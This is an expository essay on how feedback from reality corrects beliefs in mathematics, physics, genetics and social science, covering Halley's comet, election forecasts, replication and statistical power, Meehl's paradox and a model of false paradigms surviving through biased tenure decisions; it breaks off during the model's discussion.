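# How Reality Corrects Beliefs in Mathematics, Physics, Genetics and Social Science

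## What it means for reality to correct a belief

The reliability of a field of research depends partly on how its members learn that they are wrong. In mathematics, a colleague may find the line where a proof fails. In physics, an experiment may produce a measurement that the theory ruled out. Sociologists and historians often wait longer for a comparable result and can interpret it in more ways. Philosophers, statisticians and researchers who study science have asked how much of the difference in reliability between fields comes from how researchers discover their errors, and how much comes from the difficulty of the subject or the habits of the people who study it.

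The return of Halley's comet in 1759 is a clear case of a belief under test. Edmond Halley had argued that the comet of 1682 would come back, and that Jupiter's pull would delay it until about the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut then calculated the delay from Newton's law of gravitation. According to the astronomer Charles Messier's *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet*, Clairaut published a prediction in November 1758 that this orbit would take about 618 days longer than the last, and that the comet would reach perihelion, its closest point to the sun, towards the middle of April. He warned that the small quantities he had neglected might shift the date by a month. The comet reached perihelion on 13 March, so his error over an interval of 76 years was about the month he had allowed for.

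In September 2024 the historian Allan Lichtman forecast that Kamala Harris would win the US presidential election. American University's *Harris or Trump?* (2024) sets out his method, which uses 13 true-or-false statements, or "keys", about the state of the country and the candidates. If six or more are false, the party in the White House loses. Lichtman counted eight true and three false, with two that could still change, so Harris would win even if both went against her. Donald Trump won. A week later, in an interview for FOX 5 DC's *Allan Lichtman made the wrong presidential prediction in 2024* (2024), Lichtman said that the keys depend on "a rational, pragmatic electorate" and that misinformation had destroyed that condition. The university's announcement had given the forecast without any such condition.

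Lichtman admitted his wrong prediction in a video the next day and promised a post-mortem of the system, according to The National's *Election predictor Allan Lichtman explains wrong prediction amid Donald Trump's seismic victory* (2024). But one wrong answer to a yes-or-no question cannot show whether the keys are faulty, whether Lichtman scored them badly or whether 2024 was an unusual year, and the next test of the same kind is four years away.

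Elections do allow sharper tests than that. East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* (2024) reports that the political scientist Brad Lockerbie forecast 49.1% of the two-party vote for Harris, who got 49.19%. But the university singles him out as the closest of all the academics who published forecasts in one journal, and one of them had to be closest. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* reports that, among the journal's models that predicted the Electoral College, three had Harris winning and five had Trump. One near-perfect forecast out of many is weak evidence for the model behind it, though a run of them from the same model would be strong evidence.

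### Two kinds of feedback

Feedback from reality is any result that counts against a belief regardless of what people want, such as a failed step in a proof, a measurement or a wrong prediction. Social feedback is the approval, hiring, publication or disapproval that follows from what other people think of a belief. Clairaut received both when he calculated the date of Halley's comet's return. His date was about a month off, which was feedback from reality, and the fame he won for the calculation was social feedback.

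Most researchers get feedback from both reality and other people, often on the same piece of work. A physicist takes a reading, and then referees decide whether the paper is interesting enough to publish. An economist may be hired because of an inflation forecast before anyone can check it against actual inflation.

No one has time to repeat every experiment, so everyone needs social feedback from people who have checked. This feedback can pass on a correction from reality, as when a referee rejects a paper because its proof fails. The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *Why Are the Humanities Missing the AI Moment?*, thinks this link between reality and social feedback may be the most important kind of correction. If an engineer's bridge collapses, colleagues remember it for the rest of the engineer's career and trust the engineer's later claims less. In parts of the humanities and social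 sciences, Saunders argues, scholars face no consequences for having been badly wrong fifteen years ago, because their discipline has no shared standard for judging anyone wrong. He gives no data for this and admits to looking at the humanities from outside. He also qualifies the contrast, noting that archives correct historians and that finance gets plenty of feedback but still produced the crash of 2008.

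### What makes feedback strong

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" settings for learning, in which people get accurate and reliable feedback, from "wicked" ones, in which feedback is missing or biased. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's examples of a meteorologist, who soon learns whether a forecast was right, and an emergency room physician, who often never hears what became of the patient. The engineer Marc Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, discusses a later version of the idea, in which people acquire information in one setting, use it in another, and go wrong where the two do not match. A scientist who estimates how often a method works after reading only published successes has this problem.

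Feedback from reality is strong when it has five features. It comes soon, while the forecaster still remembers the reasoning and before others have built on the mistake. Halley died in 1742, before his comet returned, so its return could correct other astronomers but not him. Strong feedback is also precise, meaning the prediction ruled out most of what might have happened. The Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams (1982) put the comet's next perihelion, more than three years away, at 9.2 to 9.3 February 1986, a range of a tenth of a day. The prediction "Harris will win" is less precise because it rules out only one of two outcomes, so a coin toss would be right half the time.

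Strong feedback does not depend on the person who holds the belief. *Halley's Comet Part I Groundbased Observations* (1989) recounts that J. G. Palitzsch, an amateur near Dresden, was the first to see the comet in 1758, and that Messier found it independently in Paris the next month. But two of Lichtman's keys concern the candidates' charisma, and Lichtman scores them himself. Strong feedback also points to what is wrong. Clairaut could suspect that his month's error came from the terms his approximation left out. Most researchers cannot locate an error so easily, because a failed prediction counts against a theory and its background assumptions together, as the physicist Pierre Duhem described.

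Finally, ignoring strong feedback has serious consequences. An engineer cannot keep using a theory for long if the bridges built with it fall down. Even so, institutions find ways to ignore such feedback. A hospital, for example, can classify a death as a known complication and change nothing.

The table applies these features to four ordinary kinds of result. The entries are rough judgments about typical cases.

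| | Comes soon? | Precise? | Independent of the believer? | Points to the fault? | Costly to ignore? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | As soon as a competent reader checks it, which may take years | Yes: a step follows or it does not | Yes | Usually, down to the line | Yes, if others build on the theorem |
| Physical measurement | Days to decades | Yes: a number with a stated margin | Yes, if other laboratories use other instruments | Partly: theory, instrument or calculation | Yes, where devices depend on the value |
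| Genetic association | Months, once a second large sample exists | Fairly, though effects are often tiny | Yes, if another team tests other people | Partly: chance, the make-up of the sample or a poor measure of the trait | Sometimes, as when a company develops a drug from it |
| Social survey | Often years, sometimes never | Moderately: the wording of a question can shift the answer | Partly: researchers choose the questions and categories | Seldom | Usually not |

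Each row describes a kind of claim, and one discipline contains many kinds. A survey of how people intend to vote can be checked against the election within weeks, but there may never be a comparable check on a survey of why they voted as they did. When astronomers found Halley's Comet again in October 1982, its position matched the prediction much more closely than its brightness did. According to ESA's *Comet Halley Recovered* (1985), the position was within 8 arcseconds of the prediction, less than a two-hundredth of the Moon's apparent width. The brightness was magnitude 24.2 against a predicted 23.1, or nearly three times fainter than expected. Gravitation determines a comet's path very tightly but doesn't determine its brightness.

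### Finding an error and dropping it

Self-correction is the tendency of a field to find its errors and drop them from what it teaches and builds on. People who argue about it often treat three questions as one: whether anyone could detect an error, whether anyone does, and whether the field then drops it. A field may fail to detect errors that it could detect, or detect them and not drop them.

A mistake in an analysis may be impossible to detect once the data are gone. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, the medical researcher John Ioannidis (2012) observed that very little of the raw data behind papers only twenty years old is likely to be available, and that open data and analysis code were the exception even for papers published the week he was writing.

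Other errors are visible in published papers but remain uncorrected. At least 20% of psychology studies may have inconsistencies in their basic descriptive statistics, according to Scientific American's *When Scientists Don't Correct Errors, Misinformation and Deadly Consequences Can Follow*. Readers can catch some of these with arithmetic, but few check. For example, if 20 people give whole-number ratings, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a printed mean of 3.48 is impossible. In a text on the Fetzer Franklin Fund's site, the psychologist Simine Vazire asks for both openness, so that critics can find errors, and a culture that rewards them for doing so.

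Even a well-publicized failure to replicate may change little. In 2015, psychologists learned that many of their findings did not replicate. Good Science Project's *When Does Science Self-Correct?* describes how, in 2022, researchers were citing the failed findings as often as the successful ones and seldom mentioned the failure.

Ioannidis classifies the possible histories of a claim by the results of the first study and its replication. A replication may confirm a true discovery or, if faulty, wrongly reject it. A sound replication may refute a false discovery, which is the textbook form of self-correction. A false discovery may also survive because the replication repeats the first study's bias, which he calls a "perpetuated fallacy". If nobody tries to replicate it, it remains an "unchallenged fallacy". Ioannidis suggested that these two kinds of fallacy may make up most of the circulating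 evidence in several fields, including many areas of psychology. This was a conjecture in 2012, because the large replication projects had not yet reported their results.

He also rejected the common reply that science obviously makes progress. A field can add correct results every year while false ones accumulate faster. In 2025 Agley, Deemer and Allison described categories of error that a field's general progress is unlikely to remove, with examples from studies of gardening and obesity. But they write in *Errors in Science* that they believe, but cannot prove, that science has become more rigorous over time.

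### What one study can show

In much of genetics, psychology and social science, researchers get feedback from reality as statistical results, and the strength of that feedback depends on a few quantities. Suppose a team tutors 50 pupils and compares their test scores with those of 50 others. Scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two-thirds of pupils score within 15 points of the average. Suppose also that tutoring really raises scores by 3 points.

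Those 3 points are the effect size, which is how large a difference is, regardless of whether it is statistically significant. Here it equals 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. The researchers cannot measure the effect directly, because some groups of 50 happen to contain stronger pupils than others. The typical error in their estimate, known as the standard error, is 15 × √(2/50) = 3 points, as large as the effect.

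A significance test compares the observed difference with what chance alone would produce. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if tutoring had no effect. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which in this study requires a difference of about 5.9 points in either direction. The p-value is not the probability that tutoring has no effect. It also does not measure importance, since with 25,000 pupils in each group, a difference of a third of a point would be significant.

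Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The true gain is 3 points and the threshold for significance is 5.9, so this study detects the gain only when chance adds at least 2.9 points to the measured result, which happens about 17% of the time. The other 83% of such studies find nothing significant, although the tutoring works. Nearly all of the studies with significant results report a gain of at least 5.9 points, almost double the true gain.

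A replication tests a published claim with data not used in the original study. If a second team repeats the study with another 50 pupils in each group, it will most likely fail too, and the failure will be only weak evidence against the claim. With 400 in each group, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points and the power to detect a gain of 3 points rises to about 80%. A failure then counts against a gain of 3 points, and very strongly against the 6 points that the first team may have published. Low power therefore weakens feedback from reality even among honest people, because both sides can keep their original beliefs after a low-powered replication fails.

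### The thesis and what would count against it

The thesis examined here is that fields differ in how strongly feedback from reality constrains what their members believe, and that where feedback is weak, preference, career interest and social pressure can influence results more. It contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that weak feedback lets false beliefs last longer. The second is that the beliefs that last tend to be ones that members want to be true or that help them succeed. The first could hold without the second, because underpowered studies could fill a literature with errors that favour no particular conclusion.

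It would count against the thesis if mathematicians or physicists kept their errors as long as psychologists do. It would also count against it if researchers with opposed political views analysed the same data and showed no tendency to reach the answers they favour, or if a field adopted much stronger tests, kept the same people and incentives, and still published the same share of false results.

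A rival explanation is that people and societies may be harder to study than comets, because more causes are at work, effects are smaller and regularities change from one decade to the next. These difficulties would produce unreliable findings even if researchers' preferences and ambitions had no influence. Saunders, who holds a version of the thesis, also concedes a gap in the argument for it. Laboratory experiments show individuals defending what they already believe, but a discipline is made up of many individuals working under institutional rules, so the inference from individuals to disciplines could be wrong.

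In a field with weak feedback, agreement about a belief is poorer evidence for it than the same agreement would be in a field with strong feedback, but weak feedback does not show that any particular belief is false.

The evidence differs by field. Mathematicians have records of errors in published proofs and, more recently, programs that check every step. Physicists have measured the same constants repeatedly, so anyone can compare the early values and their stated margins of error with later ones. Geneticists changed their method for linking genes to traits, which allows something close to a before-and-after comparison. Social scientists have replications, scored forecasts, experiments in which many teams analyse the same data, and citation records that show which findings researchers keep using after a failed test.

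## Why a failed test constrains some theories more than others

The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce thought that science grows because its methods correct their own mistakes. In 1898 he credited every type of inquiry with a "vital power of self-correction" (Bakalis, 2010, *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*). His main argument was that induction, his word for testing a theory by experiment, may lead to a wrong conclusion, but further tests of the same kind must eventually correct it. He wrote in a manuscript, *A Neglected Argument* (1908), that persistent induction will shrink an error below any size we name in advance. He thought we can be as sure of this as we are that a fair coin, tossed often enough, will eventually land heads.

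Nobody can say how many tosses that will take. Malcolm Rutherford, whom Bakalis cites, objected to economists who applied Peirce's idea to social policy, because Peirce promised correction only in the indefinite long run. Researchers in a field could teach an error for a century without contradicting Peirce's claim.

Deborah Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, defends a version of Peirce's thesis that does not depend on the long run. On her reading, we should ask whether the test in hand would have caught the error. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would very probably have been less favourable had the hypothesis been false. In the paper's continuation, *(Part 2) Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2005), she imagines weighing someone by ten well-calibrated methods, all of which show almost no change over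 some period. We can infer that any change was very small, because ten such methods would be very unlikely to all miss a large one. By contrast, Peirce refused to count as scientific what he called the "pooh-pooh argument", in which someone accepts a claim merely because nobody has evidence against it.

Larry Laudan, in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, traced the idea of self-correction through nineteenth-century writing on scientific method. He objected that a method can show a theory to be false without supplying a better one. Mayo notes that Laudan distinguished a strong form of the thesis from a weaker one. In the strong form, scientists have a method for finding a theory closer to the truth than the one they refuted. The weaker form requires only that they can recognize such a theory if someone proposes it.

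By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by about 43 arcseconds a century on modern figures. They sensibly went on using the theory, because it worked almost everywhere else and nobody had a better one until Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. A field may therefore be slow to drop an error that everyone can see. Laudan, in *Philosophy of Progress*, argued that scientists can at least compare how well the evidence supports two rival theories, even if they have no grounds for thinking that either is getting closer to the truth.

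Felipe Romero Toro, in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, argues that scientific self-correction depends on funding for experiments, experimenters' biases and what journals accept, as well as on statistical method. Bruner and Holman, in *Self-Correction in Science*, reply that correction remains possible if researchers aim at the truth and keep developing new methods of inference.

### Which assumption was wrong

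Karl Popper thought scientists should look for refutations, because no number of successful predictions can prove a general theory. If a theory implies a prediction and the prediction is false, the theory is false. *Philosophy of Science circa 1950-2000* explains that this step needs only deductive logic, and that Popper rejected the idea that evidence could positively support a theory. Peirce had earlier argued that a theory earned some belief by passing tests it would probably have failed if it were false. Popper thought that passing such tests gave a theory only a good record so far.

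Popper's step is valid, but a scientific theory rarely implies a prediction by itself. *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* sets out the usual scheme, in which the scientist deduces the prediction from the theory, starting conditions and auxiliary hypotheses, which are the other assumptions the test needs about instruments, data or background theory. If the prediction is false, at least one of these premises is false, but logic alone does not determine which. Duhem made this point about physics in 1906.

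In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Astronomers could have blamed Newton's law, the observations or the assumption that they knew of every large planet. Urbain Le Verrier rejected the assumption and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. He later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet inside it. Astronomers searched for that planet for decades without finding it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's law.

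In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He argued that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs, including, in principle, their logic. If nothing else limited these changes, a failed test would constrain physicists no more than it constrains historians, and taste or social pressure would determine which beliefs people gave up.

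Duhem himself disagreed, holding that scientists use "good sense" to decide when an excuse has become unreasonable, though *Historical Consolation for the Relativist* criticizes him for leaving this idea vague. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, takes Duhem's side against the more sweeping doctrine, which he thinks confuses what is logically possible with what is reasonable. After decades of failed searches, an astronomer could still have believed in a planet inside Mercury's orbit without contradiction. But the belief would have been unreasonable, because the excuse made its own prediction, which anyone with a suitable telescope could test.

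### The experimenters' regress

Testing an excuse requires an instrument, and people can doubt the instrument too. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium cylinders that should ring slightly as a wave passes. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either there were no waves strong enough to detect, or the other physicists' detectors were bad.

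The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists on both sides and concluded that they were caught in what he called the experimenters' regress. To know whether a detector is good, physicists have to see whether it gives the correct result. But the correct result depends on whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, and physicists need a good detector to find that out. Voleti (2021), in *Experimenter's Regress*, quotes Collins as saying that the circle continues "ad infinitum". Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, notes that Collins belonged to a school that looked for social influences on all scientific beliefs, including those now accepted as true. Collins held that physicists escaped the circle by reaching a social agreement that the experiments did not force on them.

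The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists can check an instrument without knowing the answer to the disputed question. They calibrate it by giving it a signal of known size and checking whether it responds correctly. Weber's critics, for example, could feed an electrostatic pulse of known energy into a cylinder and see whether the detector picked it up. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes calibration as Franklin's main example of a strategy that validates results independently of how anyone interprets them.

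Collins answered that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by denying the assumption behind this calibration, that an electrostatic pulse affects the cylinder much as a gravitational wave would. Collins is right that no rule of logic forbade this, but some of the case against Weber did not depend on calibration. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* mentions that Weber reported coincidences between two detectors in data recorded four hours apart. Coincidences were his evidence that something from outside was shaking both cylinders at once, so finding them in those data meant that his method could find them where there was no wave. According to Nautilus, physicists agreed by 1975 that he had not substantiated the claim. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) looks for common ground between Collins and Franklin, and there is some. Physicists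 did need judgment to end the dispute, but they had several independent reasons for that judgment, and Weber would have had to explain away each of them.

Mayo makes a more general reply, drawing on Peirce's remark that induction "even corrects its premises". He meant that researchers can use flawed data to discover the flaws. In his example, far more men in a census gave their age as 21 than as 20, although people who misreport their ages usually prefer round numbers. The likely reason was that men under 21 wanted to pass for adults. A statistician who notices this can estimate how many of the men recorded as 21 were really 20 and correct the table, making it more accurate than the original answers. Peirce's data were about people, so auxiliary hypotheses in social research can sometimes be tested. But the check worked because the statistician knew roughly what a true table of ages looks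 like.

Peirce thought experimental science was better than mathematics at correcting itself. He argued that experimenters build tools to find errors, while mathematicians had overlooked a flaw in Euclid until others developed non-Euclidean geometry. He granted that once someone suspects an error in a proof, everyone soon agrees about it.

### Why physicists can test more of their assumptions

In *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, Andrin Spescha (2026) argues that whole fields differ because physicists can test, change or isolate many of their auxiliary hypotheses, while people who analyse existing data about society usually cannot. Physicists usually depend on more of these assumptions. Anyone could watch a ball roll down Galileo's inclined plane, but an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, involves millions of assumptions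 that only specialists understand. If reliability depended only on the number of assumptions, particle physicists would have some of the least reliable results in science.

Many of a physicist's auxiliary hypotheses are about equipment. If an experiment assumes that a detector responds to particles of a certain energy, a physicist can test the detector separately on a source with known properties, or compare it with one that works on a different principle. If heat or vibration might distort the result, the team can heat or shake the apparatus on purpose, measure the effect, and then build a shield that makes the assumption of "no disturbance" true or nearly true. Large experiments also contain smaller ones that serve as checks on each other, and physicists sometimes set up independent "sister experiments" to compare results.

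An economist using employment records to test whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment must decide which regions to compare, which years to include, how to count part-time workers and what other causes to allow for. Ten such decisions with two reasonable options each allow 1,024 different analyses. Researchers call these choices researcher degrees of freedom, and Spescha describes them as auxiliary hypotheses that all look equally true although many are false. When many teams analyse the same data, they often reach noticeably different answers.

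The economist also has nothing like the physicist's known source. Statisticians test their methods on simulated data, where they set the right answer themselves, but then they have to assume that the real data arose in a similar way. The usual safeguard is a robustness check, in which the analyst repeats the calculation with a few decisions changed. If the answer stays the same, those decisions do not matter much, but if it changes, the check does not show which version to believe.

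A physicist who repeats an experiment gets new data, which may reveal a fault, whereas an economist who runs another analysis on the same data gets another chance to find something by luck. In Mayo's medical example, researchers compare women who take hormone replacement therapy with women who do not, on 20 separate measures, and the therapy affects none of them. If the measures are independent and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that reports only a significant measure will still give its p-value as below 0.05.

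P-hacking means searching through analyses for a significant result. Spescha distinguishes a fragile kind, in which the result disappears if someone changes a minor decision, from a robust kind, in which the researcher keeps searching until a cluster of similar analyses agrees. Other researchers can expose a fragile result by reanalysing the data, but they may need new data to expose a robust one, and there may never be any for a unique event such as a particular reform or recession.

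Spescha's later paper, *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* (2026), contrasts data analysis with building things. An engineer who is wrong about a material's strength may see the prototype break, but a statistical program prints an estimate with no error message even when the analyst has chosen a bad comparison group. He adds that speed and cost matter as much as accuracy, because programmers can test an idea in seconds and economists may wait years.

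Spescha says that scientists in slow fields are not to blame, because the difficulty comes from the kind of tests available to them. This fits the claim that weak feedback lets errors last, but it does not show that the lasting errors are the ones researchers prefer. He does suggest that where facts constrain researchers less, those who produce what their colleagues like will succeed. His only example is popular lines of research in psychology whose main findings later collapsed.

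### Experiments on people and data from particles

If Spescha is right, the important difference is between kinds of work rather than between natural and social science. He accepts that social scientists who run experiments should then have some of the physicist's advantages, and that physicists who depend on complicated data analysis should have some of the economist's problems.

Psychologists can assign people to groups at random, change the instructions and run the experiment again, and they often report several experiments on one idea in the same paper. But a theory about, say, stress and memory does not specify which stressful task to use, how long it should last or what people should try to remember. The researcher has to choose, and another reasonable choice may give a different result. Spescha cites research that tested the same hypothesis with different experimental designs, each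 on a different group of participants. Overall, the results varied with the design about as much as results vary with the choice of analysis. Experimenters can therefore control a situation very well and still not know whether it represents the theory.

Laboratory biology also poses a problem for Spescha, because many of its published results have failed to replicate even though biologists can intervene directly and run control experiments to rule out contamination and similar faults. He blames small samples, sometimes only a handful of mice, and the temptation to publish the clearest images. Control over the apparatus removes some errors, but a result can still be due to chance.

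Particle physicists' apparatus is now too large and expensive to rebuild whenever they suspect a fault, so they simulate the change on a computer, which adds assumptions. To limit their own freedom in the analysis, many use blind analysis, in which they fix the method before they see the final number, or split into teams that analyse the data separately and reveal their answers together. Social scientists have begun to publish their analysis plans in advance for the same reason, though Spescha says this is far from standard. Some theories in fundamental physics are now beyond the reach of any experiment, and he thinks physicists who work on them face obstacles like those in social science.

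His comparison is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. He draws his picture of natural science mainly from philosophers who studied celebrated experiments, and his picture of social science mainly from researchers who study its failures. These sources would make physics look better than social science even if the two were more alike than he thinks. He also cites studies that rank the sciences by how much their members agree, but he concedes that scientists can agree on something false and that the rankings, which are themselves social science, vary from study to study. His claim that social science has almost no way to check its assumptions is too strong, as Peirce's census shows.

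### Meehl's paradox

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) argued that improving an experiment usually makes it harder for a false theory to pass in physics, but often makes it easier in psychology. This difference would remain even if every instrument worked and every analyst were honest.

A failed test constrains some theories more than others because some predictions are more precise. A physical theory often makes a point prediction, which is a definite number. Most psychological theories make a directional prediction, for example that anxious people will score lower than calm people on some test. The psychologist then tries to reject the null hypothesis that there is no difference or a difference the other way. But two groups of people are almost never exactly equal on anything. With enough data, the psychologist will find a difference, and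 even a worthless theory will have predicted its direction correctly half the time.

Suppose two groups really differ by 0.1 standard deviations, and a psychologist has a theory with no connection to the truth. Half of such theories predict the right direction. With 50 people in each group, as in the tutoring study, the standard error is 0.2 standard deviations. To pass a one-sided 5% test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 × 0.2, or about 0.33 standard deviations. This happens about 12.6% of the time if the theory predicts the right direction and about 1.6% of the time if it predicts the wrong one, so on average such theories pass about 7% of the time.

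With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error is 0.02 and the required difference is only about 0.033. A theory that predicts the right direction now passes almost every time, and one that predicts the wrong direction almost never does. The worthless theory gets the direction right only by chance, so it passes about 50% of the time.

Suppose a physicist's theory predicts that some quantity is 10.0, but the true value is 10.2. The physicist rejects the theory if the measurement is more than 1.96 standard errors from 10.0. With a standard error of 0.2, the physicist keeps the theory if the measurement falls between about 9.61 and 10.39, which happens about 83% of the time. With a standard error of 0.02, that range shrinks to between about 9.96 and 10.04. The true value is then ten standard errors from the prediction, so the physicist will almost certainly reject the theory.

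| Standard error | People per group in the psychologist's study | Chance that the worthless directional theory succeeds | Chance that the false prediction of 10.0 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 7% | 83% |
| 0.063 | 500 | 24% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 5,000 | 50% | Almost nil |

Meehl compared this with a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. That success would impress nobody, but he wrote that psychologists tended to treat a very small p-value as though it made the theory itself very probable, when it was evidence only against the claim of no difference.

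He had data to support the assumption that almost any two groups differ. He and David Lykken were analysing answers from more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota on 45 miscellaneous topics, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant association in 91% of the possible pairs of topics. He admitted that the argument is less convincing for experiments that assign people to groups at random, because this removes the differences that people bring with them. He still thought that almost any treatment would have some slight effect, if only by making people more alert. That is harder to accept for a treatment that may do nothing at all. If the true difference is exactly zero, a worthless theory passes the one-sided test only 5% of the time, however many people take part.

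Meehl also described how auxiliary hypotheses make the problem worse. When a prediction fails, the psychologist blames an assumption about, for example, how well the experiment produced the intended mood. The next experiment tests that assumption but relies on others that are just as doubtful. After years of this, the researcher may have a long list of publications and a professorship without having refuted or supported any part of the original theory. These career rewards come from social feedback, with almost no correction from reality. Meehl called these remarks impressionistic because he had not yet published data to support them.

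In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) admits that he had read Meehl's article many times without noticing this central point, although it is in italics in the first paragraph. He had taken the article for one more attack on significance tests, and missed that physicists test the model they care about and learn something when it fails, while psychologists test a model of no effect that they never believed. The mathematics is the same, but more data puts the physicist's favoured theory at greater risk and often makes the psychologist's favoured theory look better.

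A commenter on Gelman's post objected that a directional theory can fail, and that more data makes such a failure more informative. The worked example supports this, for the same reason that a failed replication means more when its power is high. A theory that has the direction right fails about 87% of the time with 50 people per group and almost never with 5,000. A theory that reliably gets the direction right is about 1.8 times as likely to pass as a worthless one in the small study, and twice as likely in the large one. By this measure, Meehl was wrong that success becomes weaker evidence as precision improves, but right that it stays weak, because more data cannot raise the ratio above two. The point prediction has no such ceiling, since a true prediction survives 95% of the time at any precision and a false one eventually has almost no chance of surviving.

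The same commenter pointed out that physical predictions are not exact either, because they depend on constants that physicists have to measure. But the resulting range is often so narrow that the prediction still rules out almost every other value. Social science can make point predictions too. Lockerbie's forecast of 49.1% for Harris was one, and a better count of the votes could only have made it harder for the forecast to pass. Another commenter suggested that physicists test their own theories severely because they expect their rivals to do so. If so, the norms of a field may matter as well as the form of its theories.

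Gelman advises researchers to build the best model they can, collect data until its faults appear and then improve it. He does not advise psychologists to copy physics, because he thinks too much happens in a person's head for exact laws, and the precise models that social scientists do have are simplifications that nobody expects to fit. This view is close to the rival explanation for unreliable findings, that people are harder to study than planets.

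A more modest remedy, which Serlin (2002) recommends in *Constructive Criticism*, keeps the directional prediction but tests it against a range of values chosen in advance instead of against zero. Suppose the psychologist in the example must show that the difference is larger than 0.2 standard deviations. With 50 people per group, the worthless theory now passes about 1% of the time, and with 5,000 it practically never does, so better data again makes the test harder to pass. The psychologist still has to justify choosing 0.2, and a theory that predicts only a direction gives no reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.05, the worthless theory would again pass about half the time in a large enough study.

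## Mathematical models of how false theories survive

Even a weak test catches some false theories, so a field that keeps testing should eventually get rid of them. The American economist Milton Friedman made a similar argument in a 1953 essay on method. He accepted that social scientists lack the experimental evidence physicists have, but thought false theories would still be "weeded out", only more slowly. If he was right, weak feedback slows a field down but does not change which theories it ends up accepting. Michaillat writes in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences* that many economists believe this.

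The economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) tested Friedman's conjecture with a mathematical model in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*. They found that he was right if scientists are unbiased, but that a false theory can last forever if scientists favour candidates from their own school when hiring.

### Two theories competing for posts

In the model, every scientist in a field holds one of two paradigms, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for the framework of theory and method that a research community shares. One paradigm describes the world better than the other, but nobody knows which. Scientists with tenure (a permanent post) train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and keep it for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist decides whether each student gets tenure, and students who don't get it leave the field. The field progresses when σ, the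 share of tenured scientists who hold the better paradigm, rises.

Evaluators judge tenure candidates by the quality of their research. The better paradigm helps people do good research, but luck and talent matter too, so evaluators make mistakes. Akerlof and Michaillat treat the decision as a statistical test with two kinds of error. The probability of denying tenure to a candidate with the better paradigm is α, and the probability of granting it to a candidate with the worse one is β. They call 1 − β, the probability of denying tenure to a candidate with the worse paradigm, the "power" of the science.

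Power here is a property of the tenure test, not of a study. The two kinds of power are related, because evaluators can hardly tell good theories from bad ones if no study can distinguish them. But a field with excellent experiments has low power in this sense if its evaluators ignore them. High power is also not enough by itself, because a test that rejected 90% of worse-paradigm candidates and 88% of the others would have a power of 0.9 but would barely distinguish the two groups.

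The model then adds homophily of strength ε, which means that evaluators favour candidates who share their views. With α = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, evaluators who hold the better paradigm deny tenure to 32% of candidates who share it (0.4 × 0.8), while evaluators from the other camp deny tenure to 48% of those candidates (0.4 × 1.2). The bias changes β in the same way and is equally strong in both camps.

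Averaged over all evaluators, the better-paradigm candidates' chance of tenure minus the worse-paradigm candidates' chance is

J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ,

and the share σ changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ),

where λ is the rate at which each tenured scientist trains students. As long as both camps have members, λσ(1 − σ) is positive, so σ rises when J is positive and falls when J is negative. J is zero at the threshold

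σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β)ε)].

With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the threshold is ½ × (1 − 0.1/0.18), or about 0.22.

| Share of evaluators with the better paradigm | Tenure chance, better-paradigm candidate | Tenure chance, worse-paradigm candidate | What happens to the better paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.6% | 58.0% | It shrinks |
| 22% | 55.6% | 55.6% | It holds steady |
| 50% | 60.0% | 50.0% | It grows |
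| 90% | 66.4% | 42.0% | It grows |

A better paradigm that starts with fewer than 22% of the posts dies out, because most of its candidates face evaluators from the other camp. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat 2017), an earlier version of the paper, took the idea from experiments at the University of Chicago. Entomologists put two species of flour beetle in a jar and expected the fitter one to take over, but either species could die out. The beetles eat eggs and prefer the other species' eggs to their own, so the more numerous species had an advantage.

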